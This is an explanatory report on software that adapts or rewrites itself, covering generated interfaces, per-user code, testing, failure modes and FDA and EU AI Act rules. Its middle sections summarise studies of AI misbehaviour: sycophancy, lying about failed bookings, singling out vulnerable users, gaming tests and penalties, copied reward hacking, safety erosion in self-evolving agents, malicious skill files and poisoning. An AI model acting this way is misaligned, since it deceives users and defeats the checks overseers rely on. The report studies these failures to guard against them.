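*Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the product, reports how people rated the pages. The researchers took 100 requests that people had typed into a public chatbot-testing site, dropped eight unsuitable ones, and showed each pair of results to two raters. The raters preferred the generated page to an ordinary formatted text answer 82.8 per cent of the time, and preferred the text 13.9 per cent of the time. When the alternative was a page that a freelance developer had made for the same request, they preferred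 the developer's page 50.0 per cent of the time and the generated one 35.3 per cent, and had no preference in the rest. Each developer's page had taken three to five hours to make and cost $100 to $130.

The pages often took a minute or two to generate, but the raters saw finished copies. Someone who had to wait might have preferred a text answer they could read in 30 seconds. The raters were also judging answers to other people's questions, and their preferences don't show how well a page would work in use. For example, they could prefer a loan calculator that gets the repayments wrong.

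Recorded preferences can improve generated interfaces. *AlignUI* (2026) collected 720 preferences from 50 people about qualities such as predictable results and saved effort. A language model then used these records to design interfaces for six new tasks. More than 70 other people rated these interfaces as closer to what they wanted than those the model designed without the records. Because the preferences come from a group, the method doesn't adapt an interface to one person's habits.

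### Changing the program before anyone asks

ReqEvolve and Google's generated pages both require a request. The SelfEvolve paper proposes a later version that would monitor how people use its functions, look for repeated failures and start improvements by itself. That would remove two safeguards. A request states a purpose, and people who have asked for a feature will probably look at the result. People who didn't ask for a change may not notice it, or may assume that everyone's program looks the same.

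Differ, a company developing adaptive software, wants its software to respond to both users' requests and their observed behaviour. Its co-founder Iris ten Teije described the plan in a 2026 conference talk published as *The Pipeline Is Dead* (ten Teije, 2026). She argues that companies ship one version to everyone because correct changes used to be expensive, which made it impractical to maintain a separate version by hand for each user. If changes become almost free, a company can instead supply a shared base, which Differ calls the stem, and let each user's copy diverge from it.

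Her example is an investor whose customer database was built mainly for salespeople. The investor keeps recording who introduced her to each founder, so the system adds a place for introductions. It also replaces fields she always skips with information she uses more, and moves the kinds of deals she often looks up higher in the list. The example is a scenario and includes no measurements from a working product.

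One technology chief told ten Teije that a single AI-generated codebase was already hard to reason about, and that running millions of them would multiply the problem. Ten Teije's answer is that a bad change should affect only one person's version, and that Differ should be able to reverse it without a new software release. Developers could also put parts of the program, such as payments and login, off limits, or require a form to keep certain fields. For every change, the system would record the behaviour that prompted it, the recommendation that followed and the exact alteration. Ten Teije presents these as requirements in the talk and doesn't explain how Differ enforces them.

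Isolation would solve part of the freight company's problem. The system could hide the dangerous-goods field from a customer who never used it while keeping it for customers who ship batteries. But one person's needs also change. A customer who has shipped only books for a year may send a laptop next month, using a form that no longer has the field. A developer could prevent this by marking the field as one the system must not hide, but would have to know the legal rule first.

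Differ describes a system that only makes recommendations as a reasonable start, but the eventual goal is one that people trust to act without asking the developer each time. *The Decisions We Keep for Ourselves*, an essay by someone who builds self-rewriting software, suggests that better performance won't be enough to earn that trust. It cites experiments from 2019 in which people readily accepted an algorithm's answers on tasks they considered objective, such as forecasting the weather, but resisted them on matters of taste. They preferred jokes chosen by other people even when the algorithm better predicted what they would find funny. By analogy, a team may let software tune its servers but object when it redesigns the sign-up page, even if more people sign up. The experiments did not involve software that changes itself, so the analogy is untested.

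### Leaving the reshaping to users

The research lab Ink & Switch shares Differ's goal of fitting software to individuals, but wants those individuals to make the changes themselves. *Malleable software* (Litt, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) calls for tools that anyone can adapt with little effort. The essay came out before ten Teije's talk and doesn't discuss Differ, but the two positions continue the argument between Shneiderman and Maes over direct control and software agents.

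Litt and colleagues describe doctors who used to skip irrelevant fields on paper forms and now have to fill them in because the software requires it. Differ's system might learn to hide those fields by tracking how the doctors use the software. Under the Ink & Switch proposal, the doctors would remove the fields themselves or ask a colleague with more technical skill to do it. They would know what they had removed and why, information that a click log lacks.

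According to the essay, language models that write code are useful for adapting software but not sufficient. They can easily make a new application from a description, but most people want to adjust the applications they already use, whose code they can't edit. The essay compares this to bringing a talented sous chef to a food court. New applications also tend to store their data where other applications can't use it, so they don't combine into larger tools. In the essay's view, people should also be able to make the smallest changes directly, without describing them to an AI.

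Litt and colleagues therefore want a "gentle slope", where each bigger change to the software takes only a little more skill. In a spreadsheet, for example, someone can begin by typing a number into another person's sheet, later adjust a formula, and eventually build a new sheet. They also warn against making everything individual. A hospital department needs one intake form that all its staff can use, so the staff should be able to adapt it together.

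The lab tries out these ideas in Patchwork, its own environment for shared documents and tools. While writing the essay, the team found it too long, so one author made a tool for personal use that counted the words in each section. This took a few minutes with AI help, and the author then sent the tool to another as a link. A tool for tracking requests for feedback got little use, but it had taken little effort to make and was easy to remove. These are a software lab's experiences with its own product, so they don't show how other people would manage.

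Two systems from November 2026 are designed for modifying existing applications. *Interface Quilt* generates patches that alter a program through the interface it displays, and *Injectra* adds ways to extend finished desktop applications that use web technology. Litt and colleagues point out that unofficial modifications in general are hard to maintain as the original program changes, and that a browser extension can't alter what happens on a company's servers.

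### What people change when they can

The main objection to leaving users to tailor their own software is that few of them do it. *Conversational Customization of Productivity Systems* (Sreedhar, Kaul and Chilton, 2026) cites earlier research which found that people rarely tailor their software, mostly when they first set it up, when something breaks or when their circumstances change. A follow-up two decades later found the same barriers to tailoring.

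To see whether conversation would make it easier, they built an email assistant that could write its own new features. Eight people used it with their own mail over three days. On the first day, with guidance, each proposed a feature and had the assistant build it. In later sessions, participants refined their features, looked at other people's or proposed new ones.

Most of the ideas adapted features that participants had already seen. People came to treat the inbox less as a fixed screen and more as a store of information that they could display in different ways. But some features didn't do what participants had intended, and some filtered out mail that people wanted to see. Participants watched what the features did and corrected them. This depends on noticing the mistake, and a missing message is harder to notice than a misplaced button.

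The researchers had asked people to create features, so the study doesn't show how many would have done so on their own. *Working Through Representation* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which seven people used MalleableSpace, a workspace they could reshape, for three months with no set tasks. Unlike most office workers, all seven already used AI agents every day.

### Support when no two copies match

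Per-user code would make telephone support even harder than Office 2000's adaptive menus did, because the caller may have a feature that no one else has. Budd expects that teams will still understand a product's goals, components and rules, but will no longer know every version users see.

Features written for one user have to be tested before they reach that user. In *Automated Functional Testing for Malleable Mobile Application Driven from User Intent*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that phone app makers keep their source code private and build a separate copy of the app for each request. For example, a user of the note-taking app ColorNote wanted a confirmation message before the app deleted a note. The vendor's language model would add the message to a copy of the app, which the vendor would test and then send to that user.

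Their testing tool, Aladdin, explores the app's screens to find the new feature, tries it and compares the screen before and after. The researchers took 34 real requests for six apps and prepared 144 correct versions and 64 faulty ones. Aladdin passed 81.2 per cent of the correct versions, and in a mixed trial it identified about 89 per cent of the faulty ones. If a vendor built 10,000 personal copies and 1,000 were faulty, Aladdin would, at those rates, wrongly reject about 1,700 good copies and pass about 110 faulty ones.

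Aladdin checks only the feature that the user requested. Wang and colleagues leave open how to make sure that a new feature hasn't damaged an old one when there are many different copies of the application. Features can also interfere with one another, and a vendor could realistically test only the combinations that people have.

When a fault reaches a user, an engineer would be able to see from Differ's record what code the user has and why, but not whether that code caused the fault. This is easier to find out with the email assistant built by Sreedhar and colleagues, which stores each feature as a separate module that the user can turn off. If the fault disappears when every added feature is off, one of them probably caused it. The test is less useful once a feature has changed stored data, such as by moving messages, because the damage remains after the feature is turned off. It also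 doesn't work if the model has edited the shared code directly.

Updates may be the hardest part. Suppose an application has 100,000 users with five generated features each, and a new version of the shared base breaks 1 per cent of those features. About 4,900 people would then have at least one broken feature, and the vendor might not have written any of the broken code. Somebody would have to pay for the repairs, regardless of who is legally responsible. Litt and colleagues list support and maintenance among the problems they haven't solved.

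Ten Teije proposes handling updates by merging the intent behind each change instead of the code, but offers no procedure. One possibility is to keep the investor's need for a record of introductions and have a model rewrite the feature for the new base. The details that ReqEvolve logs, including the guesses, conditions and tests, would be a good starting point. A change based on observed behaviour has no original request, so the system would have to rely on its earlier inference, which may have been wrong. Even a correct rewrite may move the button, so the investor would have to relearn where it is.

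## 2024–2026: What goes wrong when user behaviour steers the changes

People usually notice a broken feature when they try to use it, but a program that gets worse while its objective improves is harder to notice because the automatic checks count the damage as progress. Two companies have reported this problem in live products that learn from their users. Most other evidence comes from laboratories, often with simulated users or planted attacks, and some of the risks are supported only by argument.

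### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

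OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces part of the problem to users' ratings. OpenAI trains its models with reward signals, scores that make some kinds of answer more likely and others less. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

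The update passed OpenAI's automatic tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and trusted the users' response. The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same approval that had distorted the training.

OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to add tests for flattery and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better objective, but it takes longer to measure, so a company that relies on it must either release updates more slowly or release them before the results are in.

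### Models that single out the users they can mislead

OpenAI's update flattered users in general. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues found that training on ratings can also produce a model that misbehaves only with certain users. They trained language models over several rounds. In each, the model talked to simulated users, another language model rated its answers as a user might, and training made answers like the highly rated ones more likely.

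In one of their four settings, an assistant tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Simulated users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant admitted the error. After training, the assistant often claimed that the booking had succeeded or tried to talk the user out of the trip.

In another setting, which resembled therapy, every simulated user at first approved when the model encouraged harmful plans, and the model learnt to encourage them. The researchers then made the test more realistic by having only 2 per cent of users respond this way. The model learnt to recognise those users from details about their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. It scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. An average over all users would hardly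 reveal the problem either, since harming 2 per cent of them can raise the overall rate of harm by at most 2 percentage points.

The obvious remedies worked only in part. Adding examples of safe behaviour to the training did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up three-quarters of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the assistant from lying about its success, but the assistant learnt to discourage people from booking instead, which was harder for the second model to recognise as harmful.

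No real users took part, and the researchers concede that one of the four settings was unrealistic. Most of the experiments used a small model, though larger models also became more harmful. OpenAI's experience is evidence that real ratings can help push a model towards flattery, but researchers have so far observed the targeting of vulnerable users only in the laboratory.

### From training to code

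Both cases involved training, which changes a model's parameters and not its source code. But software that rewrites its own code can select changes in the same way. If it keeps whichever version people rate most highly, it will also keep versions that earn their ratings by misleading people.

Suppose the freight company tests two confirmation pages. One displays "Booking confirmed" immediately, while the other waits for the carrier's reply and reports any failure. Customers would probably rate the first page higher on the day they book, so the system would adopt it. Some shipments would then never leave the warehouse because the page didn't report that their bookings had failed.

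Developers can read code, which gives it an advantage over a model's parameters. A rule that treated 2 per cent of customers differently would appear as a condition in the source code, but nobody could find it by reading the parameters. This advantage shrinks when every user has a separate version, because differences between users are then normal and no developer will read them all. MOSS asks each user's permission, but that helps less with this kind of fault than with others, because people who enjoy flattery may well approve a change that brings more of it.

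### Avoiding the penalty instead of doing the task

A system can also pass a check without doing what the check was meant to ensure. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, saw this happen while training its model Composer on live use. According to daily.dev's summary of the company's account, Cursor turns records of real sessions into reward signals and releases a new version of the model every five hours.

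Composer often has to call a tool, for example to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded training examples with invalid tool calls. Composer learnt to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail a task, because those failures never counted against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad results.

Composer also learnt to put off risky edits by asking the user a question, since it faced no penalty for code it hadn't written. This is harder to correct because a question is sometimes the right response to an unclear request, and penalising all questions would make the model guess more often.

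Cursor treats each of these tricks as a sign of a bug in its training system. The training still brought modest benefits overall. According to daily.dev, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28 per cent more often, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

Agents that edit their own code can fail in the same way. *Darwin Gödel Machine* reports an agent that scored highly on a check without solving the problem the check was supposed to measure.

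### Cheating that spreads between agents

Many self-editing agents learn from a record of earlier attempts, and if that record includes cheating, later agents can learn to cheat too. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test how easily this happens. Each agent had to solve a programming problem that came with one faulty test, which correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass that test. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault.

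Seven per cent of agents using GPT-5.6 Luna cheated when they worked alone. Vaid then let agents see a shared record of their teammates' code. If the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

The wording of the instructions also mattered. Among agents with an empty record, 30 of 68 cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, compared with 4 of 68 who weren't told this. Many of the repair and self-editing systems described earlier use roughly the same rule, accepting code if it passes the tests they can see.

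Cheats spread even when they were caught. In one experiment an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats in the record went on to cheat. One likely reason is that every correct solution failed the faulty test, so a rejected cheat was still a working example of how to pass. Cheating rates were low when the record was empty, which suggests that systems should remove rejected cheats from whatever later agents can read.

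Warnings helped if they came early. In one team experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. That number fell to 12 when an honest agent posted a warning about the faulty test, and to 2 after a second warning. But once the record listed a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Cheating also lasted longer when agents kept the conversation in memory. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39 per cent cheated, so starting a new conversation for each task removes most of the effect. In a separate experiment with networks of 256 agents, a planted cheat spread to 30 per cent of agents on the first problem, but all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the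 second.

The choice of model made a large difference. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid notes that another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the task. Most of the experiments began with a cheat that Vaid had planted, and every problem had a faulty test. The results therefore show how cheating can spread once it starts, but they are weak evidence of how often it starts in real use.

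### Safety that erodes as experience accumulates

Agents can become less safe even if nobody rewards them for cheating. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents before and after they had changed themselves during ordinary work. Some retrained their own models, while others saved notes, made tools or rearranged the steps they followed.

In one test, a coding agent worked through the problems in SWE-bench Verified three times, saved notes on what had worked, and then received harmful coding requests. In another, an automatic search rearranged an agent's steps to make it better at programming. In a third, the researchers gave seven models short histories of past cases and customer ratings to see whether they would copy whatever had earned high ratings at the expense of the user or the company. The researchers also tried adding a simple written caution to each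 agent's instructions.

| What the agent gained | What the researchers measured | Before | After | After, with the caution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from coding work | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Notes from coding work | Harmful requests carried out | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| New order of steps | Harmful requests carried out | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |
| Histories of ratings | Answers that harmed the user or company | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |

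Cautioning agents to treat their notes or histories as references and decide for themselves improved safety in every case but never restored it to its original level.

In the new order of steps, the agent wrote three answers and then picked one. This looked harmless, but the agent tended to pick the most detailed answer, which is often the most dangerous one when the request is harmful.

The researchers also followed a simulated customer service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved well until about round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. Shortly before, it had granted an unreasonable refund request and received a high rating, and from then on it associated refunds with good ratings. A company that tested such an agent only in its first week could easily miss a change like this.

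Agents can become less safe even when they learn only from harmless tasks. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save experience only from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful ones. All seven models became less safe on all three benchmarks. On one set of web tasks, GPT-4o carried out 50 per cent of harmful requests, up from 37 per cent, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet carried out 23 per cent, up from 17 per cent.

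To test whether longer instructions were the cause, the researchers replaced the saved experience with other text of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was then 38 per cent, almost the same as at the start. The saved experience probably had an effect because notes from completed tasks describe how to carry on but rarely when to stop. Saving examples of refusals made the agents more cautious, but also led them to refuse some harmless requests.

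### Skills that carry harm into later tasks

Saved skills can cause harm even when the later request is innocent. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a coding agent to add a script that sends local settings files to a team's server, and to save this as the standard procedure. Much later, someone asks for the standard scripts in a new copy of the project. The agent follows the saved skill and writes a script that sends the private settings to an outside address.

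The researchers tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills. Each worked through 25 sequences of nine malicious tasks and nine related harmless ones, followed by three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the saved skills carried over from one task to the next. All 21 combinations saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the new session.

When the researchers replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, the average rate of harm fell from 13.1 to 1.5 per cent. This does not contradict the finding that harmless experience makes agents less safe, because Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents would obey harmful requests, while Mao and colleagues tested whether they would do harm when asked for something harmless.

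The learning method EvoSkill led to harm in at least a quarter of the final tasks with every agent, while another method, SkillOpt, led to none. Mao and colleagues also built a safeguard called SafeEvolve, in which a language model reviews each new skill and deletes any unsafe steps. If a task later ends in harm, the system counts this against the skills the agent used and eventually retires them.

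On OpenClaw, SafeEvolve cut the rate of harm in the new session from 21.3 to 4.0 per cent, but the agent's success rate on the harmless tasks also fell, from 53.3 to 40.7 per cent. A second version, which also tested repaired skills on harmless work before accepting them, had a success rate of 52.0 per cent and a rate of harm of 5.3 per cent. This is probably the better trade-off for most users. All the agents ran on the same language model and half of their practice tasks were malicious, so these rates don't estimate the risk in everyday use.

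*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues that an agent's collection of tools works like a ratchet, because a tool that proves useful stays even if it is dangerous. This is plausible for systems that never delete anything, but SafeEvolve's retirement rule shows that designers can make the process reversible.

### Malicious skills and false records

Attackers have already put malicious skill files where agents can find them. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) examined 98,380 skills and confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 630. *MalSkills* (2026) searched about 150,000 and flagged 620, and a manual review confirmed 400 of them. They came from all seven of the public registries it searched. Three of those registries advertise security checks, but they held 262 of the malicious skills. These counts don't measure how many people installed a malicious skill or were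 harmed by one.

*MalSkillBench* (2026) attributes the problem partly to how easily anyone can write and publish a skill. The harmful part of a skill may be in a script, the description or the written instructions. A scanner that looks only for harmful code would miss a harmful instruction in plain English.

Agents are poor at spotting such threats unless told to look. Shao and colleagues hid malicious code in copies of popular public projects and asked agents to turn the projects into tools. The most cautious of six models refused only 7.3 per cent of the time. When instructed to assess each project's safety first, it refused 69 per cent of the time.

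Self-modification makes these attacks more serious because the damage can outlast the file that caused it. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) describes how poisoned test material could lead a self-editing agent to change itself so that it writes insecure code in later, unrelated work.

An attacker who can steer the changes with false usage records may not need to supply any code. A rival of the freight company could make a good design look bad by opening the company's booking form thousands of times and always leaving at the same step. Hostile web pages already mislead browsers' JIT compilers in a similar way. ClearView's test against hired attackers did not cover this kind of attack, because its rules excluded false data.

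The company could require evidence from many separate customers before changing anything. That would make false records harder to produce, but it would also slow the system's response to a need that only a few customers have.

### What the records reveal

A program that adapts to its users has to keep records of them, and those records can be sensitive. Janus Manager saved the input that caused each crash. At a rehabilitation centre, that input could include details about a patient. MOSS reads its users' conversations to look for failures. BT's experimental website used about ten clicks to infer how people think, which they had never chosen to tell the company.

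Tools that an agent writes to protect privacy can also fail when the agent reuses them on a different kind of data. In an example from Shao and colleagues, an agent made a tool that removed personal details such as names and telephone numbers from customer records. The agent later used the tool on medical records, and the tool left in each patient's age and postal code.

Age and postal code together can often identify someone. Suppose a clinic has ten patients in each postal code, with ages spread evenly over 80 years. The chance that none of the other nine shares a given patient's age is (79/80)⁹, about 89 per cent. Anyone who knew a patient's age and address could therefore usually find that person's record.

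Operators can reduce the risk by storing counts instead of full inputs, keeping records on the user's device, or deleting them after a repair. But each measure makes some changes harder. For example, a count is enough to reorder a menu, but a repair routine usually needs the exact input that caused the crash.

### Frequent users count for more

Most objectives add up visits or actions, so frequent users have more influence on how a program changes. Suppose ten of the freight company's customers make 50 bookings a month each and another 90 make one each. A new form saves the frequent customers 2 seconds per booking, because they know which fields they can skip, but slows the others down by 10 seconds while they work out what to do. Total booking time falls by 100 seconds a month, although the form is slower for 90 of these 100 customers.

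Together, the frequent customers save 1,000 seconds a month and the others lose 900. A system that measured average time per booking would adopt the new form, even though the form slows down 90 of the 100 customers. If the system gave each customer equal weight, it would calculate an average loss of 8.8 seconds per booking and reject the form.

Even with equal weighting, harm to a very small group, as in the study by Williams and colleagues, barely changes the average. A system can catch this harm only by reporting results separately for different groups, which requires someone to decide which groups matter and collect enough data on each. Separate reporting may also require more personal information, such as whether a customer has a disability, so protecting small groups can conflict with protecting privacy.

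The freight example is hypothetical, but it shows that adaptive software can improve the average result while making things worse for some people. It is hard to tell how often this happens, because only overall results are published for most live trials.

### When a system outgrows its evidence

A system that keeps enlarging itself may eventually fit its records so closely that it can no longer generalise from them to new cases. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, call the underlying conflict the utility–learning tension. A change can improve a system's immediate results while weakening the conditions it needs to learn from data.

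Suppose a program predicts from a shipment's weight whether the customer will need the dangerous-goods field. It calculates a polynomial, such as a + bx + cx², where x is the weight, and answers yes if the result is positive. The highest power of x is the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree 1 can switch between yes and no only once as the weight increases, but one of degree 19 can switch up to 19 times. It can therefore match any pattern of answers in 20 bookings of different weights, even if weight has nothing to do with the need for the field. A perfect score on those 20 bookings would not be evidence that the program can predict the next one.

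Statisticians measure this flexibility by the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of examples that a family of rules can label yes or no in every possible way. For polynomials of degree d in one variable, it is d + 1. If the dimension is finite, some number of examples is enough to bring the program close to the best rule in the family with high probability, whatever the data look like. If it is infinite, no number of examples can guarantee this for every kind of data.

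Wang, Dorchen and Jin apply this result to systems that change themselves. The guarantee holds only if the combined family of all the rules the system could reach through its own changes has a finite VC dimension. A program that may raise the degree of its polynomial without limit whenever its score improves therefore has no guarantee, even if each step looked sensible.

They propose accepting a change only if it passes two gates. The new version must stay within a size limit fixed in advance, and its error rate on separate test data must fall by more than 2ε + τ. Here τ is the smallest improvement worth having and ε allows for luck in the test data:

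ε ≈ c · √((K + ln(1/δ)) / n)

K is the limit on the VC dimension, n is the number of test examples, δ is the accepted risk of being misled and c is a constant. If c is 1, K is 10 and δ is 5 per cent, then 1,300 examples give an ε of about 10 percentage points, so the error rate would have to fall by more than 20 points. With 130,000 examples, ε is 1 point and a fall of just over 2 points could be enough. With the same number of examples, increasing K to 1,000 would raise ε to almost 9 points, so a larger system needs much more evidence to justify each change.

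The rule also limits how many changes the system can accept. If its true error rate starts at 30 per cent, the best reachable rate is 10 per cent and τ is 1 percentage point, the limit is 20. Something outside the system's control must enforce the gates so that the system cannot weaken them.

The theorem is sound, but it is hard to apply to current agents. It assumes that the data always come from the same source, but software that changes itself also changes how people use it, as Office 2000 did by hiding commands. Nobody has a practical way to calculate the VC dimension of an agent that can rewrite its harness. Learning can still succeed without the guarantee, and Wang, Dorchen and Jin acknowledge that large neural networks often work far better than these worst-case limits.

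*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) extends the argument to people's corrections, which are also data that an agent has to learn from. An agent that had outgrown its evidence might stop drawing the right general lesson from them. For example, if a user objected to one unwanted refund, the agent might stop giving refunds to that customer but keep giving them to everyone else. This is still a conjecture, but it gives developers a reason to check, after each major change, that an agent responds properly to correction as well as that its scores have improved.

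## 2019–2026: Rules for software that changes after release

Companies can decide whether to check an agent after each major change, unless a law requires it. Most product law assumes that a product doesn't change after its maker sells it. A regulator examines one version and approves it, and if the product later injures someone, a court asks whether it was defective when it went on sale. When software rewrites itself, the version that causes harm may be one that nobody examined or sold.

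Medical devices are a clear example of the difficulty, because makers usually need permission before selling them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to remain largely unchanged in use.

### From the 2019 proposal to the change plan

In April 2019 the FDA acknowledged that its existing approach to regulating medical devices was not designed for software that adapts. Its *Proposed Regulatory Framework for Modifications to Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning (AI/ML)-Based Software* distinguishes locked algorithms, which always give the same result for the same input, from adaptive ones, which change as they learn from new data. The AI devices the FDA had authorised by then typically used locked algorithms. Any later change that significantly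 affected performance or safety needed a new review, so a device that retrained itself every week might have needed a review each time.

FDA proposed that makers could submit a "predetermined change control plan" with their first application, stating how the software might change and how the maker would control each change. FDA would review the plan once, and changes within it would need no further application. The agency also limited what a plan could cover. For example, a maker with permission to analyse photographs of healing scars could not use a plan to turn the software into a test for skin cancer, where mistakes are much more dangerous.

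The proposal needed support in law, which Congress provided in December 2022. The provision covers all kinds of devices, with or without AI. FDA issued its final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. The guidance is not binding, and makers may still seek permission for each change separately.

### What a plan contains

FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) divides a plan into three parts:

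- **Description of modifications.** The maker lists each planned change, and states whether people or software will install it and whether every copy of the device will receive the same change.
- **Modification protocol.** For each change, the maker explains how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and deliver the update. It sets the pass marks in advance.
- **Impact assessment.** The maker weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

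In FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar for device makers, officials recommended that a plan for changing a device include only a few specific changes that the maker can test. One example was an imaging system that highlights possible tumours during a procedure. Its plan allows retraining to make it faster, as long as its accuracy stays above a fixed level. If a new version is 20 per cent faster and equally accurate, the maker can release it without asking FDA. If the maker wants to use the system with a different dose of the imaging drug, it has to apply again, because the plan doesn't cover doses.

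The impact assessment compares each changed version with the unmodified device. If the maker instead compared each update only with the previous version and allowed accuracy to fall by 2 percentage points each time, five updates could pass and leave the device 10 points less accurate than the one FDA had reviewed.

### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. FDA authorised it in 2024, along with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes the update that followed. Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also considers the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath.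 If any of this information is missing, the software uses version 1.

The plan required version 2 to meet the original accuracy targets. The protocol also allowed it to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than version 1. The researchers ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. Each version flagged 63 people. Version 1 was right in 34 cases and version 2 in 37.

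Version 2 of Fibresolve passed the test, which was designed to show that the update did no serious harm. The test gives only weak evidence of an improvement, because three more correct diagnoses could easily be due to chance. Some of the researchers work for Fibresolve's maker. People chose, built and tested the change, so Fibresolve is not self-modifying software. Its plan only lets the maker skip a second application to the FDA.

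### How many devices have a plan

Few device makers have used predetermined change control plans. *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) examined 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of them (5.4 per cent) had a plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

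Other counts differ from this one. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices authorised in 2024, or 16.7 per cent. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reports that FDA cleared 22 radiology devices with plans in 2025 alone. Those two figures add up to 50, already more than the 43 that Dabek and colleagues found over three years. The counts may differ because FDA's database sometimes conflicts with its summaries of individual devices. The radiology researchers settled such conflicts by hand for 9 of their 34 devices. All three studies nevertheless found that most AI devices have no plan.

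The public also sees only part of each plan. Dabek and colleagues looked for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and an explanation of how users would hear about updates. They found all four for 72 per cent of the plans. In the radiology study, none of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or how far performance would have to fall before the maker retrained the model.

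### Can a device change without anyone releasing the change?

FDA's guidance allows for changes that software installs automatically, which the agency calls continuous learning, as well as changes that need a person's action or approval. Officials at the webinar said automatic changes were more complex, suggested setting clear boundaries for them, and urged makers to discuss such plans with the agency before applying.

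It is unclear from the public record whether FDA has authorised a plan that omits the human release step, but any such plan would be an exception. Healthcare Dive reported in December 2024 that the AI devices then on the market were locked. *AEGIS*, a more recent paper on supervising medical AI, describes marketed devices as generally locked and says that even changes within an authorised plan require controlled validation. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* likewise says that under the 2025 guidance a plan is "not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

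### Substantial modification under the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has a similar mechanism. It places its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight.

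Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems or alters the purpose it was assessed for. An unplanned change to the colour of a button would do neither, so it would not count.

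Article 43(4) also provides an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider determined a change in advance and described it in the technical documentation, the change is not a substantial modification. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act doesn't specify how detailed that description must be. It is also unclear whether the exception covers a program that writes new code, since "continue to learn" more naturally describes a model that updates its parameters.

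Article 15(4) requires providers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later uses. Providers must also take measures against any loops that remain. The freight company's booking form would create a similar loop if it lost its dangerous-goods field.

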